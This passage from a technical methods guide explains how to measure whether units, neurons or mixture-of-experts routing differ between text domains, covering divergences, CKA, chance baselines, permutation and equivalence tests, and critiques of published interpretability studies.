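KL divergence becomes infinite if $P$ uses an expert that $Q$ never uses. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, $M$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats and ranges from 0 to $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If B favours experts 3 and 4, the divergence is 0.37 nats.

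Papers report different versions of this measure. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which would turn 0.37 into 0.53. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports the square root (which would be 0.60 here) because it behaves like a true distance and makes several pairs of categories directly comparable.

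The divergence can be 0 even when the router treats two domains differently. Suppose the router sends nouns to expert 1 and verbs to expert 2 in legal text, and does the reverse in medical text. If nouns and verbs are equally common, the two domains have identical usage distributions. Small samples also mislead, because they produce a divergence above 0 even when the router treats both domains the same way.

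| Measure | B has the same profile as A | B favours experts 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of A from uniform use | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| KL divergence of B from uniform use | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard similarity, top 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | −0.33 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.18 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between A and B | 0 | 0.37 |

The first two rows measure *concentration*, or how far a domain departs from using all eight experts equally. They are the same whether the domains share their favourite experts or not. A finding that legal text relies heavily on two experts is therefore no evidence that those experts are specific to law, because every other domain may rely on the same two. (The 0.67 and the 0.37 come from different formulas, so they are not on one scale. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of A from uniform use is 0.16.)

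*The Illusion of Specialization* uses Jaccard similarity to measure sharing and, separately, the Gini coefficient to measure concentration.

*RA-MoE* (2026) combines them. It divides the Jensen–Shannon divergence by the gap between the highest possible entropy and the average entropy of the two distributions. Entropy, $-\sum_e p_e \ln p_e$, is high when use is spread out. The gap equals the average KL divergence from uniform use, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed it, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. The ratio is 0 if the profiles match and 0.55 if B favours experts 3 and 4. One can read it roughly as the share of the concentration that the two domains do not have in common. If both domains use all the experts almost equally, the ratio is unreliable because it divides one tiny number by another.

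### Entropy over domains

A usage distribution describes how one domain spreads over the units. Tang and colleagues turned this around and asked how one unit spreads over languages. They called the measure *language activation probability entropy* (LAPE). Let $p_j^k$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which neuron $j$ is active. Dividing by the neuron's total over all languages gives shares that add up to 1, and LAPE is their entropy:

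$$\tilde p_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_{i} p_j^{i}}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k \tilde p_j^k \ln \tilde p_j^k$$

A low score means the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. *MMNeuron* (2024) applied the same formula to domains in a model that handles images and text.

A neuron that is active on 30% of legal tokens and 1% of tokens in each of five other domains has rates that add up to 0.35, so its shares are 0.857 for law and 0.029 for each of the others. The entropy of these shares is 0.64 nats. A neuron equally active in all six domains would have the maximum entropy, $\ln 6$, or 1.79 nats.

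But a neuron that is active on 0.3% of legal tokens and 0.01% of the others also scores 0.64, because the division removes the overall activation rate. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron to be active on a large enough share of tokens in at least one language. They set this threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 for LLaMA-2 70B. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) uses 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, and warns that the results depend heavily on such thresholds.

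The legal neuron, at 30%, would fail all three. This matters when a researcher applies the method to subjects instead of languages. Every token in a French text is French, so a neuron for French can be active on most of them. But few tokens in a court opinion are distinctively legal, so a threshold near 50% could exclude a neuron that is active on all of those. For subjects, the researcher needs to lower the threshold or count only certain tokens.

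Tang and colleagues also keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. A fixed percentage selects some neurons even if none in the model is specific to anything. It can also select neurons that respond to more than one domain. A neuron that is active on 30% of both legal and medical tokens, and on 1% elsewhere, scores 0.97, which may well be low enough. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that neurons shared by several languages still count as specific to those languages if their entropy is low. Researchers should check each neuron's activation rate in each domain as well as its score.

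LAPE also depends only on whether a neuron is active. Suppose a neuron's value lies between 1 and 2 on every legal token and between 3 and 4 on every other token. It is active on 100% of tokens in all six domains, so its entropy is at the maximum, yet its value alone tells legal tokens from the rest. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* proposes the *overlap coefficient*, the area that the two distributions of values, $p$ and $q$, share:

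$$\mathrm{overlap} = \int \min\big(p(v),\,q(v)\big)\,dv$$

The overlap coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that never overlap, so it is 0 between law and any other domain in this example. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the values of English neurons selected with the overlap coefficient with average values from other languages clearly harmed the model's English, while doing the same to the English neurons selected with LAPE had no measurable effect. Using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions selected almost the same neurons as the overlap coefficient, so the gain seems to come from keeping the full range of values rather than from the particular formula.

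### Whether passages cluster by domain

A researcher can also treat each passage as a point and ask whether the points group by domain. The **silhouette score** is a common way to put a number on this. For passage $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other passages in its own domain, and $b_i$ its average distance to the passages of the nearest other domain:

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

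The score, averaged over all passages, ranges from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. This measure would have been useful to Hipolito Garcia and colleagues, who judged from plots whether their traces clustered.

The silhouette score can be low even when the model separates the domains well. Suppose each domain is a cloud of points in 4,096 dimensions, with a spread of 1 in every dimension, and the centres of two clouds are 10 apart. Along the line between the centres, the clouds hardly overlap, so a simple classifier would make almost no mistakes. But the score uses distances across all 4,096 dimensions. Two passages from the same cloud are about 90.5 apart and two from different clouds about 91.1, which gives a score of 0.006. A domain can also score low because its passages are varied. If drug labels and research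 articles form two distant groups, each medical passage is far from half of its own domain.

A high score is ambiguous too, since the passages might be grouping by layout or length. You also can't tell from the score which units are responsible.

### Why CKA needs paired texts

Researchers often compare two layers, or two models, with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The idea is to compare the relations between texts and not the activations themselves. Feed the same $n$ texts to both layers. Put the first layer's activations in a matrix $X$, with one row per text, and the second layer's in $Y$, and subtract each column's average. The matrix $XX^\top$ then contains a similarity for every pair of texts according to the first layer, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second.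 CKA measures how well these two tables agree:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, so it is a comparison of those two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1.

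CKA only works if each row of $X$ comes from the same text as the matching row of $Y$. Legal and medical passages run through one model have no such pairing. Suppose three legal passages have activations 1, 1 and −2 on a single unit, and three medical passages also have 1, 1 and −2. CKA is then 1, but if the researcher lists the medical passages in another order, as −2, 1 and 1, it drops to 0.25. The model and the passages are the same in both cases, so CKA can't measure how similarly the model represents law and medicine here.

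CKA also does not depend on which units are active, since shuffling the columns of $Y$ or rotating the whole space leaves it unchanged. This helps when comparing two models, whose neurons have no common order. But CKA cannot show that the same neurons are active in two domains, because two entirely separate groups of neurons could produce a score of 1.

Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA can change under an invertible linear transformation, such as one that stretches some directions more than others. Mitra and Kumar incorrectly describe it as unchanged by all such transformations. Kornblith and colleagues also show that this property would be a defect. A measure that had it would give every pair of representations the same score whenever each vector had at least as many entries as there were texts, provided the texts' vectors were linearly independent. Four hundred passages with vectors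 of 4,096 numbers would meet that size condition.

CKA has a milder version of the same problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that long vectors and few texts raise CKA even when two representations are unrelated. Mitra and Kumar report an average CKA of 0.9997 between English and French in Mistral-7B and conclude that the two languages have almost fully converged. But they computed it only on the tokens that both sentences in a pair share, and accepted pairs with as few as three shared tokens. Random vectors of that model's width would score above 0.99 on a handful of tokens, so the figure is weak evidence of convergence.

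### Pairing texts across domains

CKA can compare how one model represents two languages if the inputs are paired by translation. For example, row 5 of $X$ could hold the model's activations for an English speech, and row 5 of $Y$ its activations for the Finnish translation.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used translated pairs across two models. Their measure is *mutual k-nearest neighbours*. For each text $x$ in a dataset $\mathcal D$, they find the $k$ other texts with the most similar activations in one layer, $U_k(x,f)$, and in another, $U_k(x,g)$, and count how many the two lists share:

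$$M_k(f,g) = \frac{1}{k\,|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\big|U_k(x,f)\cap U_k(x,g)\big|$$

They used $k = 10$ and the activations on each text's last token. On 2,048 English web texts, layers at similar relative depths in different models tended to give each text similar sets of neighbours, and layers at different depths gave less similar sets. This held for every pair among 24 models.

They then gave English book passages to one model and the German translations to another. Agreement was lower than with a single language, but layers at similar depths still matched weakly. The middle layers were more similar to one another than to early or late layers. Some relations between texts therefore persist when both the language and the model change. No model received both languages, so the experiment does not show how similar English and German are inside a single model.

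It is also unclear which relations survived. In one of Wolfram and Schein's English examples, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten nearest neighbours of an article about climbing. Many of these texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, which may have contributed to the agreement. In translated books, names, numbers and passage length could have a similar effect, since they change little in translation.

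A researcher can write matched pairs of legal and medical sentences, since legal texts have no medical translations to use. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) builds inputs that follow the same abstract rule in two vocabularies with no tokens in common, and compares the model's activations on them with CKA at each layer. A legal and medical version might pair "If the tenant pays late, the landlord may end the lease" with "If the patient reacts badly, the doctor may end the treatment". These sentences share "if" and "may end the", so some of the similarity would come from the words. They are also simpler than real court opinions or medical articles, so a result from them might not hold for natural text.

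### Comparing relations within each domain

*Second-order comparison* also avoids the need to match legal passages with medical ones. The researcher computes relations between layers or units separately within each domain, then compares those relations across domains.

For layers, the steps in a 32-layer model are:

1. Run the legal passages and compute CKA between every pair of layers. Both layers receive the same passages, so the rows match. This gives 496 numbers.
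2. Do the same with the medical passages.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists of 496 numbers.

For units, the researcher replaces CKA with the correlation between two units' activity over the passages of one domain. An expert's activity in a passage is the share of the passage's tokens that it receives. Correlating over single tokens would not help in the eight-expert layer, because each token goes to only one expert. Eight experts give 28 correlations per domain, one for each pair. These can reveal differences that usage distributions miss. For example, experts 1 and 2 might each receive 40% of the tokens in both domains, but their shares might peak in the same passages in law and in different passages in medicine.

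Wolfram and Schein found that relations between layers can depend on the text. They compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B with the version Google trained to follow instructions. On web text, corresponding layers of the two models had similar neighbours at every depth. On prompts that test instruction-following, the later layers were much less alike. A researcher who used only web text would have concluded that the extra training barely changed these relations.

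A high second-order correlation is easy to get, however. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer before, so neighbouring layers are similar in every domain, which is enough to make the two lists correlate. Some patterns over depth appear even without training. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, in *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis*, used a related measure, SVCCA, to compare pairs of models on the same test texts. In untrained models with random weights, the score was 0.139 higher at the first layer than at the last. In trained models this gap was 0.428, so training did matter, but about a third of the gap could have come from depth alone. A researcher who compares layer relations can limit this problem by comparing only pairs of layers the same number of steps apart.

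Features that account for much of the variation in activations can also hide the effect of other features on a similarity score. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared many pairs of small networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates tables of distances between inputs. The scores were a poor guide to which tasks the networks shared, because some features dominated the distances. A feature for document layout could similarly dominate a comparison between legal and medical text.

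### When similar inputs inflate the score

Two texts that look alike will probably have similar activations in almost any layer of almost any network, so CKA and RSA can be high because of the texts, whatever the network has learned. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this with image networks in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They randomized two networks by adding heavy noise to their weights, then compared the first layers on 20 images. CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for two related networks, one of which had received further training on similar images.

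Their correction starts with a table of similarities between the raw inputs, $K^0$. They then subtract as much of it as a linear regression can explain from the similarity table of each network, $K$:

$$\tilde K = K - \hat\alpha K^0$$

After the correction, CKA fell to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the related ones, so the related networks scored higher, as expected. The correction helped mainly in early layers. In another test, they tried to tell 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA identified all 50 pairs, while ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of them, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block onward, neither version identified more than 4%.

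For text, $K^0$ could come from shared words or from the model's input embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer. Word counts would not work for translated pairs, which share few words, but a researcher could subtract a separate table built from names, numbers and passage length. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, reports that CKA can also overestimate similarity when certain features usually occur together in the texts, and that its value can change considerably when the texts come from another distribution. CKA scores from two domains are therefore not directly comparable unless the researcher has checked how varied the texts are in each.

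### Matching the measure to the claim

Most of these measures concern activity. To support claims about role and importance, the researcher has to switch units off and record how the output changes. These changes are easy to compare across domains, even without paired texts, because the model scores the same set of possible next tokens whatever the input. If switching off a neuron lowers the score for "payment" in legal text but for "kindness" in letters, the two lists of changes will have a low cosine similarity.

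| Claim | Suitable measures | Not enough on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Activity: the same units are active in both domains | Jaccard similarity of top-k sets; Jensen–Shannon divergence for expert use; overlap coefficient for strength; LAPE to shortlist units, followed by their separate rates | Concentration within one domain; CKA or silhouette score, which do not identify units |
| Role: the units respond to the same things and have the same effect | Correlations between units within each domain, or activations on paired texts; together with the cosine between the output changes that ablation causes in each domain | Any measure of activations alone, including CKA on paired texts |
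| Importance: the output depends on the units equally | Necessity score in each domain; for many units, rank correlation between their ablation effects, along with the sizes of those effects | Firing frequency, mean activation or router weight |

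## Separating real overlap from chance and real difference from noise

Suppose a layer has 64 experts, and the 8 used most on legal text and the 8 used most on medical text have a Jaccard similarity of 0.60. To judge whether 0.60 is high, a researcher needs to know how much two random sets of 8 experts would overlap, and how much the top 8 from two samples of the same domain would overlap.

### Overlap by chance

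If someone picks $a$ units and then $b$ units at random from a total of $n$, each unit in the first set has a probability of $b/n$ of also being in the second. The expected number of shared units is therefore

$$E\,|S_A \cap S_B| = \frac{ab}{n}$$

Two random sets of 8 experts, drawn from the same 64, share one expert on average (8 × 8 / 64 = 1). Two sets that share one expert contain 15 different experts in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 1/15, or about 0.07.

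Individual pairs of sets vary a lot around this average. About a third of random pairs share no experts, and about 5% share three or more, which means a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.23. In a model with 40 such layers, around two layers would reach 0.23 by chance.

For two sets that each hold a fraction $f$ of all units, the expected similarity is approximately

$$J \approx \frac{f^2 n}{2fn - f^2 n} = \frac{f}{2-f}$$

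If each set holds 0.1% of all neurons, the Jaccard similarity expected by chance is about 0.0005. LLaMA-2 7B has about 352,000 neurons, so each set would have 352, and two random sets would share about a third of a neuron on average. Two real sets that shared 10 neurons would have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.014. That is almost 30 times the chance level for neurons but a fifth of the chance level for experts, so raw Jaccard scores for neurons and experts are not comparable.

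### Units that are busy everywhere

The formula assumes that every unit is equally likely to be in a set, but some units are among the most active on almost any text. Suppose 4 of the 64 experts are in the top 8 for every domain. Chance then affects only the other 4 places, which go to 4 of the remaining 60 experts. Two random choices of 4 out of 60 share 0.27 experts on average, so the expected overlap is 4.27 experts and the Jaccard similarity is about 0.36.

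Whether to use 0.07 or 0.36 as the baseline depends on the claim. If the claim is that law and medicine use many of the same experts, the baseline should be 0.07, because the four busy experts count as real overlap. If the claim is that law and medicine have something special in common, the baseline should be 0.36, because any two domains would share those four.

With thousands of neurons, a researcher can estimate the second kind of baseline by drawing random sets matched on frequency:

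1. Sort all neurons into bins by how often they are active on text from outside the two domains, such as general web pages.
2. Replace each neuron in the legal set with a random neuron from the same bin, and do the same for the medical set.
3. Calculate the overlap between the two new sets.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The average is the baseline, and the spread shows how far luck can move it.

The frequencies used to bin neurons have to be measured on non-legal text, because otherwise a legal neuron's activity on legal text would affect which bin it falls into. For an ablation, the random units should also match the tested units in layer and typical activation size, since switching off strongly active units usually changes the output more.

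### Matched features in a clinical test

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three models 60 descriptions of patients' symptoms, with and without multiple-choice answers at the end. As a control, they used random features matched on size. Comparing domains requires the same kind of control as their comparison of answer formats.

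At each layer they studied, they chose three SAE features that respond to medical text. They compared these with 30 random features whose mean activation was between half the lowest and twice the highest mean among the medical features. For each feature, they divided the difference between its peak activations in the two formats by the average of the two peaks. The resulting score is 0 if the peaks are equal and 2 if the feature is active in only one format.

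Without the matching, many of the random features would have been inactive on these prompts. A feature that is inactive in both formats scores 0, which counts as perfectly stable, so inactivity alone would have made the random group look stable.

In Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, the result reversed with depth. On the cases that the model got right in both formats, the medical features' average score minus the random features' was:

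| Layer | Medical minus random | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | +0.01 | −0.03 to +0.05 |
| 24 | +0.23 | +0.18 to +0.29 |
| 31 | −0.22 | −0.24 to −0.20 |
| 41 | −0.11 | −0.14 to −0.09 |

The medical features changed more than the random ones at layer 24 and less at layer 31. Fraile Navarro and colleagues explain that most of the features they selected at layers 12 and 24 respond to medical words, including words in the answer options. The deeper features peaked almost entirely within the patient's description. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the medical features changed less than the random ones at all four layers tested.

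The two groups were matched on size but still differed in where their features peaked. The random features tended to peak on the answer options, which exist in only one format. On the patient's description alone, both groups scored below 0.01, as they had to, because with causal attention the answer options cannot affect the tokens before them. The gap at layer 31 therefore reflects where the features peak and is not evidence that medical features are less affected by a change of format than others.

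The size of the gap is also uncertain. At layer 31, the random features scored 0.12 on average in one analysis and 0.74 in another. Redrawing them 1,000 times in the first analysis mostly gave values between 0.07 and 0.17, so the details of the matching presumably matter as well as the draw. Anyone comparing domains should match the random units on any property that could also explain the result, perhaps the kind of token on which they peak.

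### The split-half ceiling

A researcher can measure how much the top 8 experts for law vary through sampling alone by splitting the legal passages into random halves, finding the top 8 experts in each half and measuring the overlap between the two sets. Repeating this with many splits, and doing the same for medicine, gives an average within-domain overlap. This average serves as a ceiling because the top experts for two different domains are unlikely to overlap more than those for two halves of the same domain.

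The cross-domain figure should also use half-samples, comparing half of the legal passages with half of the medical ones. Smaller samples give noisier sets, so comparing the full samples could produce a figure above the ceiling.

As an illustration with invented figures, let the chance level be 0.07, the within-domain overlap 0.80 and the cross-domain overlap 0.60. Rescaling gives

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.07}{0.80 - 0.07} = 0.73$$

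The overlap between law and medicine is thus 73% of the way from chance to the ceiling. The two domains share six out of eight experts (a Jaccard similarity of 0.60), and the 73% does not measure that share. With a chance level of 0.36, which allows for the four busy experts, the same data give 55%. A study should therefore report the raw overlap, the chance level and the ceiling beside the rescaled number. If the ceiling is barely above chance, the denominator is close to zero, and the researcher needs more text before rescaling.

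Splitting the legal text into random halves measures only sampling noise. Putting court opinions in one half and contracts in the other also measures the differences between kinds of legal text, and will usually give a lower ceiling. If opinions and contracts overlap by only 0.62, an overlap of 0.60 between law and medicine is hardly evidence that the difference in subject affects the overlap.

### Resampling documents, not tokens

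All of these numbers need a confidence interval. It would be far too narrow if the researcher treated each token as a separate observation, because tokens in one passage share a topic, an author and a layout. If $N$ tokens come in passages of $m$ tokens each, and the activations of two tokens from the same passage have a correlation of $\rho$, the tokens are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

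independent ones. Each domain in the specimen test set has 409,600 tokens in passages of 512. Even a correlation of 0.05, an assumed value, would reduce them to about 15,400. For a neuron active on 8% of tokens, the margin of error would grow from 0.08 to 0.43 percentage points.

The *bootstrap* allows for this without an estimate of $\rho$. The researcher draws 800 passages at random from the 800 legal ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result from them. After doing this 2,000 times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

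Fraile Navarro and colleagues resampled whole cases to calculate their intervals. In one experiment, they gave Gemma 3 4B each of their 60 multiple-choice questions again with the options in all 23 other orders, and collected 1,380 answers. The model got 69.8% of them right, with a 95% interval from 60.7% to 78.3%. Treating the 1,380 answers as independent would have given an interval from about 67.4% to 72.2%, little more than a quarter as wide.

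A confidence interval computed by resampling passages does not account for the choice of sources. If the legal sample contains only court opinions and contracts, the interval shows how much the result might change with other opinions and contracts from the same collections, but not with statutes.

### Shuffling the domain labels

A *permutation test* shows how large a difference between two domains sampling alone tends to produce:

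1. Calculate the difference between the 800 legal and 800 medical passages, for example the Jensen–Shannon divergence in expert use.
2. Pool all 1,600 passages, label 800 of them "legal" at random and the rest "medical". Keep each passage whole.
3. Calculate the difference again with the new labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, and count the number of times, $b$, that the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original.

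The p-value, the probability of a difference this large if the labels had no connection with the activations, is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

If the passages come in pairs, such as a speech and its translation, the shuffle should only swap labels within pairs.

With 1,000 shuffles, $p$ can't fall below about 0.001. Fraile Navarro and colleagues report this value for several probes, which means only that no shuffle matched the real result.

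The number of possible arrangements also limits how small a p-value a permutation test can give. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, used this limit to test whether language models notice impossible statistics. They wrote a marketing claim with a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment on 14 regions, half of which saw the advertisements. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so no permutation test on them could give a p-value below about 0.0003. Of the six models that reviewed the claim, the best identified the flaw 23% of the time.

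The same limit applies to shuffling whole sources. Two legal and two medical sources allow only six arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.17. Four sources per domain allow 70, which lowers it to 0.014. Both values double for a measure that ignores direction, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because swapping the two domain labels leaves it unchanged. With two sources per domain, a small p-value from shuffled passages shows that these collections differ, but whether the domains differ is a matter of judgement.

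### Testing thousands of units at once

If none of the 352,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 7B differed between law and medicine, testing each one at the 0.05 level would still produce about 17,600 "legal" or "medical" neurons. The *Bonferroni* correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.00000014. A permutation test would need about seven million shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

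Recording only the largest difference among all the neurons in each shuffle takes less computation. A neuron passes if fewer than 5% of shuffles produce a largest difference at least as big as its own. A thousand shuffles are enough, and the method accounts for neurons that tend to be active together. The researcher should first divide each neuron's difference by its usual variation between passages, so that a few very variable neurons do not set the threshold for all the others.

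This method is strict, because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. For a list of candidates, a researcher may accept that some are wrong and control their share with the *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $r$ at which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{m}\,q$$

All neurons up to that rank go on the list. With $q = 0.05$, at most 5% of the list should be false alarms on average, provided the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. For a list of 10,000 neurons, the largest p-value could be no more than 0.0014.

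Even when a list of domain-specific neurons is correct, their measured differences between domains are exaggerated, because neurons get onto the list partly by luck. The researcher should therefore choose the neurons using one half of the documents and measure the differences on the other half.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show invariance

A large p-value can mean that two domains are alike or that the sample was too small to tell. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give an example of each. They trained probes to recognise emergencies and scored them by *AUC*, the probability that a probe ranks a random emergency above a random other case (0.5 is guessing). On the patient's description, the AUC in Gemma 3 4B was 0.954 with multiple-choice answers and 0.962 without them, a difference that was not significant. On the last token before the model's answer, the AUC was about 0.08 lower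 than on the description, in both formats. That drop was ten times as large as the difference between formats, but with 60 cases it was not significant either.

We have good reason to believe that the first pair really is alike, because causal attention makes the model process the description the same way in both formats. Nothing guarantees a similar likeness between legal and medical text.

To show invariance, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*. The structure passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside a margin the researcher fixed beforehand. The invented examples below compare how often a neuron is active on legal and medical tokens, with a margin of one percentage point in either direction.

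| Passages per domain | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.3 | −1.5 to 2.1 | No | Undecided |
| 800 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.8 | No | Invariant within the margin |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | Yes | Invariant within the margin |
| 800 | 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.7 | Yes | Undecided |
| 800 | 2.4 | 1.9 to 2.9 | Yes | Domain-specific |

The row with 5,000 passages shows why significance is a poor test in the other direction too. With enough text, almost any neuron will differ significantly between law and medicine, though perhaps by too little to matter. (The usual 5% version of the equivalence test needs only a 90% interval, so these examples are slightly strict.)

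Choosing the margin is the hard part. It might be the typical difference between two sources within one domain, measured on separate texts, or the smallest difference that noticeably changes the model's output. The noise floor is a bad choice because it shrinks as the sample grows, which would make invariance harder to show with more data.

A claim of invariance across all six domains covers 15 pairs, and the interval for every pair has to lie inside the margin. Because the claim fails if any pair fails, it needs no correction for multiple tests. But a researcher who searches thousands of neurons for invariant ones does have to correct for the number of tests.

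### Baselines that only see the words

A difference can pass all of these tests and still reflect only wording. Legal and medical texts use different words, so a classifier that just counts words will separate them almost perfectly. If a probe does equally well, its accuracy is not evidence that the model represents anything about the subject beyond word choice.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, faced this problem with moral questions. Some of the questions ask whether an action is acceptable given a social rule, and others ask whether it is acceptable given its outcomes. Shi trained a probe on layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B to tell the two framings apart. The baselines were two classifiers trained only on word statistics and a hand-written keyword detector. The first test used 240 questions built from the same templates as the training questions, and the second used 32 questions that Shi wrote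 with new wording.

| Classifier | Accuracy, same templates | Accuracy, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Single-word statistics | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Word-pair statistics | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Keyword detector | 0.879 | 0.750 |

The probe's perfect score on the templates doesn't show that it picks up more than word statistics, because both word-based classifiers matched it. On the new wording, both classifiers fell to chance, and Shi concludes that the probe does pick up more than the word statistics of its training templates. The probe's lead there was 0.094 over the stronger classifier, or three questions out of 32, and 0.156 over the weaker one. Shi mistakenly reports 0.156 as the lead over the stronger classifier.

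The probe got 19 of the 32 questions right, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.74, so its accuracy may be no better than chance. Twenty of the questions form ten pairs that share a scenario, so there are fewer than 32 independent cases. Half of the questions are also about law, so both the subject and the wording changed for those.

Another of Shi's tests supports the same conclusion. Shi trained the probe on three sources of questions and tested it on the fourth, for each source in turn. Accuracy was at least 0.90 on three of them but only 0.517 on the one where both framings open with the words "Given that". Shi acknowledges that the keyword detector beat the probe and claims only partial generalisation. Even that claim seems too strong until someone repeats the test with several hundred rewritten questions.

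A word-based baseline should be given the same transfer test as the probe. Pradhan and Goley trained probes to tell whether an analyst's message describes a suitable statistical method. They used messages about venture capital, marketing or public health for training and tested the probes on a different subject. The mean AUC across subjects was 0.83 in Qwen3 32B and 0.92 in OLMo 3.1 32B.

The amount of jargon in a message cannot explain the probes' success. Within a single subject, the share of technical terms separated the two kinds of message well. But the messages with suitable methods had less jargon in venture capital and marketing and more in public health, so a classifier that used only jargon scored 0.33 across subjects, worse than guessing.

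Message length is a more serious alternative explanation, because the messages with unsuitable methods were shorter in all three subjects. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.81 when Pradhan and Goley trained and tested on the same subjects. After they removed the direction that tracks length from OLMo's activations, the probe's AUC across subjects fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so length seems to explain part of the result but not all. They removed length and jargon separately, each along a single direction, so a combination of surface features could still contribute to the rest.

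## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

The router selects a fixed number of experts for every token, so researchers have less to decide about what counts as active than they do with most units. This makes activation patterns easy to record, but published studies disagree about whether experts specialise by domain.

Doubts that experts specialize by topic go back to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), in which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues described a model with eight experts per layer. They compared routing on subsets of the Pile and found no obvious patterns by topic. The router seemed to follow syntax more closely than subject. Developers of some later models, including OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, reported that different collections of text activate different experts. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) consider Mixtral an exception. They think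 its developers probably built the experts from an already trained dense model, which would leave the experts similar to one another.

### The Standing Committee

*The Illusion of Specialization* makes a stronger claim than Mixtral's developers did, arguing that a small group of experts in each layer, the "Standing Committee", dominates regardless of domain. The study covers three models. For each token, OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, DeepSeek-V2-Lite 6 of 64, and Qwen3-30B-A3B 8 of 128. The test texts are questions from MMLU. The researchers regrouped its 57 subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law.

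The procedure has three stages:

1. Run each question through the model and record the weight that the router gives to every expert at the last token. Average these weights over all the questions in a domain.
2. Calculate a silhouette score for each domain. Only domains with a high enough score go on to the next stage.
3. Rank the experts in each domain by average weight. The candidates are those that make the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, where $k$ is the number of experts the router selects per token. A candidate joins the committee unless another candidate has both a better average rank and a steadier one.

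Any two domains shared most of their top eight experts. The Jaccard similarity between their sets averaged about 0.87 in all three models, which means that about 7.5 of the eight experts were the same. Random sets of eight would score about 0.07 in OLMoE and 0.03 in Qwen3. The lowest score for any pair of domains was 0.53, in Qwen3.

In the layers the paper highlights, committees have two to five members and hold up to 70.5% of the routing weight. The router gives weight to only a few experts, so that share is less impressive than it sounds. The table compares the reported shares with those the committee would hold if all selected experts had equal weight.

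| Model and layer | Committee members / experts selected | Share with equal weights | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 / 6 | 66.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 11 | 3 / 6 | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 5 / 8 | 62.5% | 67.0% |
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 2 / 8 | 25.0% | 29.7% |

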